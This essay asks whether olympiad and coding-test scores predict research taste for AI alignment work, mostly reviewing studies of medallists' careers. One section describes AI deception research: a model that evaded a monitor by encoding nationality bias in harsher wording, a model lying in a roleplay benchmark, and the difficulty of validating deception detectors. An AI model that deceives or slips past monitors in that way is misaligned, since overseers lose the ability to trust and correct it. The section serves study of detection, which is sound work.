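# Does competition-style selection find people with good research taste for alignment?

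## What are competition-style selection and research taste?

Competition-style selection means choosing people by their scores on timed problems whose answers the examiners already know. School mathematics olympiads work this way, as do the coding tests software companies use to screen applicants. Research taste is the judgement that guides open-ended research decisions, such as which problem to take, which experiment to run, which result to believe and when to stop. AI alignment is a young field that has to pick a few newcomers from many candidates, and it does so partly by contest scores.

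Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a few months of paid research under an experienced mentor. One of the best known, MATS, has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021. Its summer 2026 programme ran for 12 weeks, either remotely or in Berkeley or London, with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. Most fellows work on their own project. They settle its scope with their mentor in the early weeks and present a poster at the end.

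*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the fellowship's admissions data, puts the summer 2026 round at about 120 offers for some 2,200 applicants, or one in eighteen. Successful applicants range from undergraduates to senior engineers, so reviewers cannot simply compare publication lists, and a common scored test is convenient. But such a test seems at odds with the job. MATS advises people who mainly want "tightly scoped tasks with well-defined answers" to think again before applying, yet the coding test in its admissions has consisted of such tasks.

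### An olympiad and a coding test

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, and more than 110 countries send teams of up to six. Contestants get three problems and four and a half hours on each of two consecutive days, and work without books, calculators or computers. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and full marks require a complete proof. IMO's *Regulations* (2025) require every proposed problem to be new and to come with a solution. A Jury of team leaders approves the marking schemes before the contest begins. During the first half hour, contestants can send the Jury written questions about unclear wording.

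About half of IMO contestants win medals, so "IMO medallist" is a broad label. Gold, silver and bronze are awarded in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) lists 55 gold, 105 silver and 189 bronze medals for the 2026 contest, a total of 349 among 666 contestants. Contestants reach the IMO through national selection, so even those who win no medal are far stronger than typical mathematics students.

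MATS used a coding test from the company CodeSignal. CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021) describes one 90-minute project in four levels. In the sample task, the candidate builds a simplified file-hosting service. Level 1 covers uploading, fetching and copying files, and level 2 adds a search. At level 3 files can expire after a set time, and at level 4 the candidate writes a command that restores the whole system to an earlier moment. Good design helps because sloppy code from level 1 is hard to extend at level 4. But the candidate is given all the requirements, and automatic tests check whether the program meets them. CodeSignal turns the results into a single score between 200 and 600, with bonus points for finishing a module completely. CodeSignal's *What to expect when you take the General Coding Assessment (GCA)* describes another format, with four separate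 questions in 70 minutes.

### Research taste

Neel Nanda works at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and mentors MATS fellows. He defines "taste" broadly as the intuitions and judgements that guide a researcher's decisions wherever feedback is slow and the space of possible moves is large and open. LessWrong's *Research Taste* (2025), a tag page on a forum where many alignment researchers write, defines it more narrowly as the intuition that leads researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. The difference matters for testing because Nanda's definition covers decisions whose results arrive at different speeds. A researcher may learn within the hour whether they read a plot correctly, but finding out whether they chose a good problem can take months or years.

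When people talk about research taste, they usually mean choosing problems, which takes a sense of what is important, what is tractable and what others have already tried. In most projects, exploration comes next, and the researcher decides which odd results deserve another week and which are noise. Judging evidence means designing experiments that would come out differently under rival explanations, and distrusting an appealing hypothesis until it has survived such a test. Taste also includes deciding when to stop. Nanda's guide *How I Think About My Research Process* counts the decision to give up or change course among the strategic parts of research, and treats coding and paper-reading as necessary skills of a different kind.

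Confidence is a poor sign of research taste. Nanda observes that people generally become strongly convinced of their intuitions well before those intuitions deserve it, which should worry anyone who selects by interview. He also thinks people mostly learn taste rather than being born with it. If he is right, a test of beginners can at best detect the potential to develop it.

Work samples are selection tasks that copy part of the job. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant's diary of seven applications, records a perfect 600 on the MATS coding test but no offer from MATS. The same applicant won a place on another fellowship, Astra, whose selection process included a five-hour assessment in which candidates formed hypotheses on a given topic, ran experiments and prepared a presentation. Nanda has applicants for his own MATS places spend about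 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice (*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*). In 2026, about 400 MATS applicants took a research-taste test alongside the other assessments (*A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*), so MATS evidently now measures taste separately from coding.

### A triangle game and a deceptive model

A well-posed problem has a fixed statement and a checkable answer. Problem 4 of the 2026 IMO is a good example. Shan-Yu makes a paper triangle. Mulan cuts it in two with a straight line through one corner, Shan-Yu throws away one piece, and they continue with the other. Mulan wins if the triangle ever has an angle of exactly θ, a value that both players know from the start. Contestants must find every θ for which Mulan can force a win.

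*IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) proves in about a page that the answer is 180°/n for any whole number n ≥ 2. If some angle of the triangle is a multiple of θ, say kθ, Mulan cuts it into θ and (k−1)θ. Shan-Yu loses at once if he keeps the piece with θ. If he keeps the other piece, the multiple falls by one, so he eventually loses.

When θ is 180°/n, Mulan can always produce such an angle. She first cuts along an altitude, which leaves a right-angled triangle whichever piece is kept. If she hasn't already won, she then cuts from the right angle so that one of the two angles the cut makes with the opposite side is a multiple of θ. Those two angles add up to 180°, which is nθ, so the other is also a multiple of θ and each piece has an angle she needs.

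For every other θ, 180° is not a multiple of θ. Shan-Yu starts with a triangle in which no angle is a multiple of θ. A short calculation with the angles shows that each cut leaves at least one piece with the same property, and he always keeps that piece.

Finding this takes more than technique, because a contestant has to guess the answer before proving it, try cases, and drop an approach that isn't working. On problem 3 of the same contest, Chen describes a common family of strategies that fails at n = 5, and anyone who had spent the morning on it needed to notice that. So contests do require people to explore and to know when to stop, over a period of hours. But the contestant never has to wonder whether the problem is worth solving. An answer exists, school mathematics is enough to reach it, and the Jury has already agreed what a full solution must contain.

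An ill-posed problem leaves the goal, the method or the test of success to be worked out. One example from alignment is finding out whether a model is strategically deceiving the people who oversee it, meaning that it tries to give them a false belief because that helps it achieve something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers cannot yet properly check a proposed detector because they lack the necessary examples of behavior that is certainly deceptive and behavior that is certainly honest.

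Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as deception. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without considering what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs by predicting what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications under a reward favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model described the disfavoured applicants in harsher language, which got past the monitor. It could have been bluffing like the poker player or repeating a learned behaviour like the dog, and we can't tell which from the summaries alone.

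Roleplay makes it even harder to label a response as deceptive. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, and added stage directions describing its own rigidly upright posture. When asked who would be most likely to write prompts like those in the benchmark, it very often guessed an AI researcher. An actor who speaks false lines on stage is not deceiving the audience, and it is unclear whether Gemini was deceiving anyone.

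A model's beliefs may also change. The team told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They think the prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would be training a detector on mislabelled data.

Smith and colleagues examine five workarounds and find each useful but incomplete. For instance, researchers can treat a model's written reasoning as the evidence of its intent. But they would then mislabel as honest every deception that the model does not spell out, so a detector could score perfectly on the data while missing the most dangerous cases.

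Work since then has left the question open. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists four approaches to measuring strategic deception, including varying the model's incentive to lie and probing its internal representations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a probe that separates deceptive responses from a control set almost perfectly, but notes that detection methods often fail when researchers apply them to a different type of lie. Researchers first had to decide that deception was worth studying, and they still have to decide which of these results to build on, whether a narrower target such as plain lying would do, and when to abandon a detector that keeps almost working.

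### What it means for a test to predict

A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, five people with contest scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 might go on to publish 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 papers, respectively. Both averages are 3. Multiplying each person's distance from the average score by their distance from the average number of papers, then adding the results, gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. The squared distances add up to 10 for the scores and 10 for the papers, so the correlation is 8 divided by the square root of 10 × 10, or 0.8.

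Predictive validity is the correlation between a selection measure and later performance, which evaluators have to define. At MATS, performance can mean mentors' ratings, which cover domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, according to *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* Suppose that test scores average 500 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 50, that ratings average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the predictive validity is 0.3. A candidate who scores 550 is one standard deviation above average on the test, so the best forecast of their rating is 0.3 of a standard deviation above average, or 7.3. But ratings among all the people who score 550 would still have a standard deviation of about 0.95, compared with 1 for the whole group. Such a test can be useful for selecting from 2,200 applicants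 even though it predicts each applicant's rating poorly.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", suits outcomes with only two values, such as success and failure. It is the chance that a measure ranks a random successful person above a random unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two people who succeeded scored 560 and 520, and three who failed scored 540, 500 and 480. There are six ways to pair a successful person with an unsuccessful one, and the successful person has the higher score in all except 520 against 540, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

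The outcome matters when interpreting a real figure of almost that size. *MATS fellow selection* reports an AUC of 0.82 for the composite score that MATS gave each application in the summer 2026 applicant pool. The outcome was whether at least one mentor's stream ranked the applicant, so the AUC measures agreement between two stages of selection, before anyone had done any research.

### Three claims in one question

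People who ask whether contests find good alignment researchers often conflate three claims. The first is that contests predict research output, such as papers, citations and prizes. The second is that they predict taste. Output doesn't establish taste, because a strong problem-solver whose supervisor picks every question can publish a lot without ever choosing a good question. The third and most demanding claim is that contests predict taste in alignment. In Nanda's experience, taste often transfers poorly from other fields, and the deception case suggests one reason. A young mathematician is used to knowing what a finished proof looks like, and has had little practice deciding what would count as an answer.

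These claims need different evidence. A count of medallists' papers is direct evidence of their research output. It is evidence of their taste only to the extent that papers reflect judgement, and of their taste in alignment only if judgement formed in mathematics also carries over to alignment.

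## Do olympiad medallists do better research later?

On average they do, and in mathematics the difference is large. Most of the evidence comes from two economists, Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule. *Invisible Geniuses* (2020) tracks how all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000 later fared in mathematics. In a later project with Yuyan Jiang, Agarwal and Gaule measure how often medallists from five olympiads win major scientific prizes.

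### What a higher score predicts

Agarwal and Gaule used each contestant's score from the last year they competed. They looked for doctorates in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer database of over 200,000 mathematicians, and for papers and citations up to 2015 in MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's index. They also noted who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour in the field, and who had won a Fields Medal, a top prize for mathematicians aged 40 or younger. Because the list starts with contestants rather than famous mathematicians, it includes people who went on to do something other than mathematics.

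The average contestant scored 16 points out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. About 22% earned a doctorate in mathematics. After controlling for contest year and country, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations.

Contestants who scored 11 points (one standard deviation) higher than otherwise similar contestants were 11 percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate, a difference equal to half the average rate. Over 11 points, 2.6% more publications per point compounds to about a third more, and 4.3% more citations per point compounds to about 60% more.

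Many contestants never published any mathematics, and zero has no logarithm, so Agarwal and Gaule added one to every count before taking logarithms. In their percentages, a move from no papers to one therefore counts as a doubling. The 2.6% also combines two effects, since high scorers are more likely to become mathematicians, and those who do may publish more.

In a longer working paper, also called *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) found that among the roughly 1,000 contestants with a mathematics doctorate, each additional point was still associated with 2.4% more publications and 4% more citations. Among people from the same contest year who took doctorates at the same university, the figures were 1.7% and 2.8%. So high scorers produced more within the profession, in addition to entering it more often and getting into better departments.

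Even so, an IMO score is a poor guide to any one person's career. Agarwal and Gaulé found that scores alone account for about 8% of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations. That corresponds to a correlation, or predictive validity, of about 0.28 (the square root of 0.08). This is respectable for a two-day exam taken by teenagers, especially since everyone in the sample had already come through a national selection.

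Points on the hard problems predicted later success in mathematics more strongly than points on the easier ones. The hard problems are normally numbers 3 and 6, the last on each day's paper. Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point on these was associated with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for a point on the other four. The figures were 0.19 and 0.10 percentage points for speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and 0.07 and 0.02 for winning a Fields Medal.

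Hard problems may be better predictors because they are more like research, in that a contestant has to explore for longer without knowing which way to go. It may also be that most strong contestants solve the easy problems, so only the hard ones tell the best apart. The data fit either explanation, and the gap between hard and easy problems in predicting doctorates is small enough to be chance. Scores predicted doctorates even among the 371 gold medallists, for whom each extra point was associated with a 3.6 percentage point higher chance of earning one.

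### Do the medals themselves help?

Winning a medal may help people get into better universities or convince them that they belong in mathematics, so medallists could do well later even if the contest measured nothing relevant to research.

Agarwal and Gaule tested whether medals help later success by comparing contestants just above and below the boundaries between medals. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 earned a silver. One point is partly luck, and contestants don't know where the boundaries will fall while they work, so the two groups should be about equally able. If medals help, later success should jump at the boundary, as well as rising gradually with the score.

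Agarwal and Gaule found no such jump. When they pooled the gold, silver and bronze boundaries, a better medal was associated with a 1.4 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, with a standard error of 2.5. A standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate. Publications and citations were each about 1% higher, with standard errors of 7 and 10 percentage points. These results make a large effect on doctorates unlikely but are consistent with a modest benefit.

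The results for individual medals are much less informative. Winning a bronze appeared to lower the chance of a doctorate by 11 percentage points, which is hard to believe, and publications showed no similar drop. At the gold boundary, Agarwal and Gaule had only 352 people to compare, and the standard error for doctorates was 16 percentage points. A gold medal could therefore help a great deal without this test detecting it. This limitation matters because gold is probably the medal that impresses universities and employers most.

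In the late 1980s the IMO began to give honourable mentions to non-medallists who solved one problem perfectly. As a second check in their 2018 working paper, Agarwal and Gaulé compared such contestants from before and after the change, and again found no benefit from the award.

Neither test measures advantages that people on both sides of a boundary share. National teams typically run training camps, where contestants practise on old problems and presumably meet others who like mathematics. If that experience makes people better mathematicians, someone who scored 29 gained as much from it as someone who scored 30. This hardly matters to a recruiter, since a score is useful whether it reflects training or natural ability, but it matters more to anyone hoping to produce researchers by running contests.

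### The same score in a poorer country

Contestants from low-income countries scored about 3 points more than those from high-income countries, but at any given score they were 15 percentage points less likely to take a mathematics doctorate. They also had about 29% fewer publications and 43% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule give these shortfalls as 34% and 56%, but those figures are differences in logarithms, which overstate large falls when read as percentages.

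Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to have competed more than once, so on this measure they had less practice. This is some evidence against the explanation that poorer countries coached their teams harder, which would make their contestants' scores overstate their ability.

Opportunity seems a better explanation. Agarwal and Gaulé found that contestants from low-income countries went abroad for doctorates about as often as those from rich countries, and that nearly all of the gap in doctorates came from those earned at home. In *The Economics of Talent* (2025), an issue of the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, Agarwal suggests that medallists from these countries may lack access to top universities, institutional support and global networks.

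This makes it harder to judge a contest by its contestants' later research output, because a contestant who never published may have lacked either talent for research or a university where they could do it. Part of the unexplained variation in output therefore reflects circumstances that no test of ability could have predicted.

### Medallists compared with other mathematicians

Recruiters more often choose between a medallist and a good graduate who never competed than between two IMO contestants. So Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists with all 89,068 people who earned a mathematics doctorate between 1990 and 2010, including 9,049 from the ten top-ranked departments.

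The working paper gives the clearest breakdown. The table below shows how each group differed from other graduates of the same year. The publication figures are again based on the number of papers plus one.

| Group | People | Publications | Invited to speak at the Congress | Won a Fields Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates of top-ten departments | 9,049 | 1.1 times as many | +1.0 percentage points | +0.05 percentage points |
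| Silver and bronze medallists | 520 | 3.1 times as many | +3.7 percentage points | +0.4 percentage points |
| Gold medallists | 145 | 3.5 times as many | +8.0 percentage points | +3.3 percentage points |

An olympiad medal was a much stronger predictor of later research success than a doctorate from a famous department. Medallists also outperformed their doctoral classmates, which suggests that better supervisors don't fully explain their success.

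Agarwal and Gaule report that an olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of a top-ten department. The comparison covers only people with mathematics doctorates, so it leaves out gold medallists who went into other work. The ratio also depends on very few people. A rate of 3.3% among 145 gold medallists is about five Fields Medals, and one-fiftieth of that rate among 9,049 graduates is about six. One more or one fewer Fields Medal among the gold medallists would change the ratio by about ten. The Fields Medal's age limit probably helps olympiad winners too, since it favours people who show their ability early.

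### Five olympiads and the major prizes

The newer paper, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025), uses a wider set of prizes. It reports that olympiad medallists win 10% of the world's most prestigious science prizes, though there are only about 1,000 medallists a year. They win these prizes at 20 times the rate of graduates of top universities. About 3 in 100 IMO gold medallists win a major prize, 60 times the rate among alumni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

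Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) reported lower figures in a November 2024 draft. Medallists had won 5% of prizes (107 of 2,124), and their rate was 10 times that of top-university graduates. One in 56 IMO gold medallists had won a major prize, about 40 times the MIT rate.

The choice of prizes probably explains part of the change. The draft used a generous list of about 125 awards, which included any prize whose Wikipedia page averaged at least five views a day, or two for early- and mid-career prizes. If medallists do best at the very top, a stricter list would raise their share. But removing prizes cannot increase the number of gold medallists who have won one, and the percentage who had won one rose from 1.8% to 3%, so Agarwal and colleagues must also have added prizes, or changed which years or which medallists they counted.

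Nearly all the increase is in the rate for gold medallists. The rate for MIT alumni hardly moved, from about 1 in 2,200 (1 in 56 divided by 40) to 1 in 2,000 (3 in 100 divided by 60). Until the reason for the increase is clear, "two or three in a hundred" is a sensible summary of the medallists' rate.

The university comparison also overstates the medallists' advantage, because the draft includes graduates in every subject. A Harvard history student, for example, counts as someone who didn't win a science prize. If a quarter of the students had studied science, and all the prizewinners came from that quarter, a twentyfold advantage would shrink to fivefold, which is still big.

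### Mathematics, informatics and the rest

Olympiad medallists' records vary greatly by subject. Agarwal and colleagues give results for each subject in the 2024 draft. The last column shows doctorates in any field, and comes from a separate sample of the 100 top scorers in each olympiad in 2000.

| Olympiad | Prizes won by former contestants, 2010–2023 | Gold medallists' chance of a major prize, against top-university graduates | Top scorers with a doctorate |
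|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 88 | about 70 times | 65% |
| Informatics | 10 | about 17 times | 46% |
| Physics | 9 | no clear difference | 66% |
| Chemistry | 1 | no clear difference | 66% |
| Biology | 0 | no prizes | 48% |

Top scorers in the physics and chemistry olympiads took doctorates as often as those in mathematics, but very few won prizes. The gap in prizes is therefore not due to fewer of them training for research.

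Some of the gap may reflect how prizes are distributed across fields. *The “Missing Nobels”* (2026), by Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, ranks the 99 most prestigious international science prizes and compares their distribution with the size of each field. Mathematics, physics and the life sciences get many prizes for their size, and computer science gets few. A count of prizes therefore probably understates the research achievements of informatics medallists, but a shortage of prizes can't explain the gap for physics medallists.

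Biology is harder to judge. Its olympiad began only in 1990, so Agarwal and colleagues counted only early- and mid-career prizes in biology, as they did in computer science. There may be no winners mostly because the medallists are young and few of the prizes were open to them. That explanation doesn't work for chemistry, whose olympiad dates from 1968. Only one prize since then is real evidence that doing well in a school chemistry contest is a weak predictor of who will make major discoveries.

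Agarwal and colleagues offer several explanations for why mathematics contestants did better. Luck and access to laboratories may matter more in other sciences. Mathematics contests may measure a kind of reasoning that is useful everywhere, or they may find stronger people because they need only pen and paper and draw on more students. Agarwal and colleagues doubt the first explanation because IMO contestants also won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than the informatics or physics contestants won in any field. But those 11 were about one in eight of the roughly 88 prizes that IMO contestants won, so most of their success was still in mathematics.

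The informatics result is the most relevant to AI, since that olympiad is a programming contest and AI fellowships use coding tests. It is encouraging, but it rests on only ten prizes spread over three grades of medal, so chance could have affected it a lot. Bronze medallists even did slightly better than silver medallists. The draft has only anecdotes about AI research, such as the three members of OpenAI's founding team who had competed in olympiads.

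### Did the medallists have taste, or were they strong solvers?

Grigori Perelman got full marks at the 1982 IMO and two decades later proved the Poincaré conjecture, which had been open for about a century. He must have needed judgement to find an approach and stay with it, but he didn't need unusual taste to see that the problem was important. Fields Medals go both to people who solve famous problems and to people who invent new theories, and citation counts don't separate the two groups either.

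Some evidence suggests that contests select for more than the ability to produce proofs. Gold medallists with doctorates published only slightly more than silver and bronze medallists, yet they were twice as likely to speak at the Congress and several times as likely to win a Fields Medal. Their advantage was in how highly other mathematicians valued their work. Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule also cite research in which prizewinners stand out for combining ideas in unusual ways, not for how much they produce. That sounds a good deal like taste, but raw problem-solving ability would produce the same pattern among the medallists, because someone who can solve harder problems will also win more honours.

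About 78% of IMO contestants did not earn a doctorate in mathematics, and about 97% of gold medallists win no major prize. Neither figure shows that the contest is a bad way to pick researchers. The 78% includes contestants who became physicists or computer scientists, and major prizes are so rare that even an excellent selection method would mostly pick people who never win one. Still, anyone who hires a gold medallist in the hope of a great discovery will probably be disappointed.

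Relying on medals would also miss many people who later excel. Of the 26 Fields Medals awarded between 1994 and 2018, 12 went to people who had never won an IMO medal. On the 2025 figures, about nine-tenths of the top science prizes go to people without an olympiad medal. Medallists can be far more likely than others to succeed even though most early stars and most later stars are different people.

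The studies provide limited evidence about work outside mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule searched online for the current jobs of the 2,272 medallists in their sample. About 24% worked in university mathematics and 13% elsewhere in universities. Each extra IMO point was associated with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of a job in university mathematics, but only a 0.2 percentage point higher chance of another academic job. These figures don't measure how good medallists' research is after they change fields, as most olympiad mathematicians would have to do to work on alignment.

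Agarwal and Gaule point out that mathematical research includes "conceptualization and hypothesis generation" as well as problem solving. They also don't think a high score is necessary for success in mathematics, because some successful mathematicians dislike contests and others discover mathematics after their teens.

Agarwal and Gaulé retell a story that shows how much competition skill and research skill can differ. In 1988, none of the six members of Australia's problem committee could solve a number theory question that West Germany had proposed for the IMO. The committee sent it to four of the country's leading number theorists, who worked on it for six hours without solving it. The Jury used it anyway, and eleven students solved it perfectly. Those students were better than the professionals at solving that problem under time limits, but they had not yet had to find a problem of their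 own. Judging whether they later did so well would require a record of which problems medallists chose and what else they could have worked on, which neither project collected.

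## Do other early tests and contests predict research success?

Like olympiads, some other early tests predict research success. Scores on reasoning tests taken at 12 or 13 predict who will earn patents, publish research and get tenure, and scores on a Finnish army test predict who will become an inventor. It is much less clear whether contests that judge teenagers' own research projects predict it any better, because most of the evidence for them is lists of famous winners.

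### A college entrance exam at age 12

In 1968 Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, met a 12-year-old who was teaching programming to the university's graduate students. *How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016) describes how Stanley gave the boy the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and later looked for others like him. In 1972 Stanley gave the mathematics part of the exam to 450 bright children from the Baltimore area. This became the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed about 5,000 people.

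In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected children with high IQs and followed their careers, but he turned away William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both later won Nobel Prizes in physics. Stanley suspected that a good test of quantitative reasoning would have identified them, so he chose a mathematics test.

The SAT suited his purpose because it is much too hard for most 12-year-olds. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, point out that few of the children had studied algebra, so they had to reason their way through unfamiliar problems. The exam was also hard enough to distinguish exceptional children from able ones at that age. By high school it no longer could, because nearly all of these children scored close to the maximum. A coding test on which many applicants get full marks would have the same weakness.

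The study recruited several groups with different cut-offs. The table shows how many in each group had earned a doctorate by about age 33. The last two columns, which cover mathematics, engineering, computer science and the physical sciences, are more relevant to research because the first two include law and medical degrees.

| Group, by score at about 12 or 13 | Any doctorate, men | Any doctorate, women | Technical doctorate, men | Technical doctorate, women |
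|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 26% | 21% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 31% | 32% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics | 50% | 60% | 28.0% | 10.0% |

Among the men, the share with a technical doctorate roughly doubles at each step. The last row includes only 24 women, so their figures are very uncertain.

### Do differences within the top 1% matter?

In 2005, 79 academics signed a letter to *Science* arguing that there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores have better scientific careers. The table is some evidence that they do, but Stanley's team recruited the three groups over a decade, and the later groups may have done better for other reasons.

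Lubinski, Benbow and Jonathan Wai therefore compared people within the first two groups. The top quarter had averaged 620 on the mathematics test and the bottom quarter 455, on a scale from 200 to 800. Twenty years later, the top quarter had significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents, and more tenured posts at the 50 highest-ranked American universities.

The advantage of high scorers does not appear to come only from staying in education longer. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) grouped 1,586 participants by their highest degree. Among those with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike, people with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) adds that the pattern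 held after allowing for university quality.

The link between early test scores and later tenure is less clear among the very highest scorers. Lubinski and Benbow's 2021 review covers two groups who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000. About 7.5% of the 320 people from Stanley's study and 4.3% of the 259 from a similar programme at Duke University had tenure at a research-intensive university. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reports tenure at major research universities for 4.1% of an older and less exceptional sample from Stanley's study. The Duke group shows little clear advantage over that sample, though the comparison is rough because the older people had had about ten more years to get tenure.

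*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 with 586 people who had been graduate students in leading American mathematics, engineering and physical science departments. By their mid-thirties, the two groups held tenure-track posts at top-50 universities at about the same rate. Patents were more common among the former graduate students, 26.6% of whom had one, compared with 14.5% of all the top scorers and 19.0% of those who had qualified on the mathematics test.

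Lubinski and colleagues find it remarkable that one exam taken before age 13 predicted success so well, and for academic posts it is remarkable. But a recruiter who already knows someone is doing well in graduate school has little reason to consider a childhood score. The test-takers' posts could also be in any subject, whereas the graduate students had all started in technical fields.

*Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) finds little consistent support for the idea that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold. But the relationship is modest. A meta-analysis cited in the paper found a correlation of 0.19 between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science. Most of the studies it pooled relied on questionnaires in which people reported their own achievements.

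Stanley's team also gave 563 of the children tests of spatial reasoning, such as recognising an object from a different angle. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. According to Lubinski and Benbow's 2021 review, the childhood scores predicted which of four kinds of output people had, such as patents or publications in biology and medicine. Clynes presents the scores as predicting how many patents and publications people produced, which doesn't match the review's description. SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in kind of output, and spatial scores for another 7.5%. Spatial tests may therefore help to show which field suits someone, but this result doesn't show that they identify the better researchers.

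### Extra teaching for the high scorers

Stanley wanted to help bright children as well as study them. He persuaded Johns Hopkins to take the boy he had met in 1968, who became an undergraduate there at 13. The study's participants could take a whole high-school course in three weeks at summer programmes. In a comment on Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, a reader quotes the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of participants in one follow-up had used some form of academic acceleration.

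The results can't safely be attributed to ability alone, because the highest scorers may also have got the most help. If they did, their scores will look more predictive than they would in a school system that ignored them. Clynes reports that children who skipped a grade were 60% more likely to earn a doctorate or patent than similarly able children who didn't, and more than twice as likely to earn a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Some of that gap probably isn't due to skipping, since children who skip grades may be keener to begin with.

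### Finnish conscripts and their patents

The Finnish army's IQ test is useful evidence here because it covers ordinary young men as well as prodigies, and the army does not send high scorers to summer mathematics courses. *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) linked IQ data from the Finnish Defence Force to census records and patents. A later version of the work, *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017), found that a higher IQ raised the chance of becoming an inventor, and that IQ mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer. The result held among brothers close in age, so it isn't just that clever men come from families that encourage invention.

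*The social origins of inventors* (2017), a Marginal Revolution blog post, quotes the paper's estimate that IQ accounts for 66% of the variation its model captures, and parental education for 16%. The model may capture only a small part of the total variation. If it explained 2% of the differences in who becomes an inventor, IQ would account for about 1.3%. Agarwal and Gaule describe the Finnish correlation as significant but relatively weak.

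The 2016 draft gave a very different split, with 81.7% for the person's own education and only 16.8% for IQ. This is probably because the 66% comes from a model that leaves out the person's own education. Clever people tend to stay in education longer, so including schooling in the model shifts some of IQ's contribution to schooling. Aghion and colleagues find that IQ has part of its effect through education.

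They also found that IQ made more difference to men whose fathers had higher incomes, which they take as a sign of wasted talent. In *Parental Education and Invention* (2023), Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues again found a strong link between parents' income and invention in data on 1.45 million Finns, despite Finland's low inequality. Some people who could have done the work never got the chance, as with olympiad contestants from poorer countries.

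### The Putnam and the Tripos

Contests for university students have a longer history, but the evidence that they predict research success is much weaker. The Putnam Competition gives North American undergraduates twelve problems in six hours and names the top five scorers Putnam Fellows. Past Fellows include the physicists Richard Feynman and Kenneth Wilson, who won Nobel Prizes, and the mathematicians John Milnor, David Mumford and Daniel Quillen, who won Fields Medals.

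The list is impressive, but it has no comparison group. To know whether the Putnam predicts research success, we would need to know how many Fellows never did research, and how well their classmates with slightly lower scores did in research.

The Mathematical Tripos at Cambridge has the same problem. Until 1909 the university ranked its best mathematics students, the Wranglers, by their marks, and called the top student the Senior Wrangler. Students spent years with private coaches learning to write out solutions quickly. George Stokes, Arthur Cayley and Lord Rayleigh all came first. James Clerk Maxwell came second in 1854, behind Edward Routh, who became the most successful coach of his time.

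Maxwell's second place in the Tripos was an excellent result, though people sometimes use it as evidence against exams. Wranglers' later successes in research are equally hard to interpret. So many British mathematicians of the period studied at Cambridge that a list of the great ones would include many Wranglers whatever the exam measured. High Wranglers could also expect a college fellowship, which paid them to stay in academic life.

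Lubinski and colleagues see their findings as consistent with Francis Galton's 1869 analysis of the Wranglers. But Galton's best-known point was that the top students got many times the marks of the weakest honours students. This is evidence that exam performance varied widely, but it doesn't show whether the top students later did better research.

### The Science Talent Search

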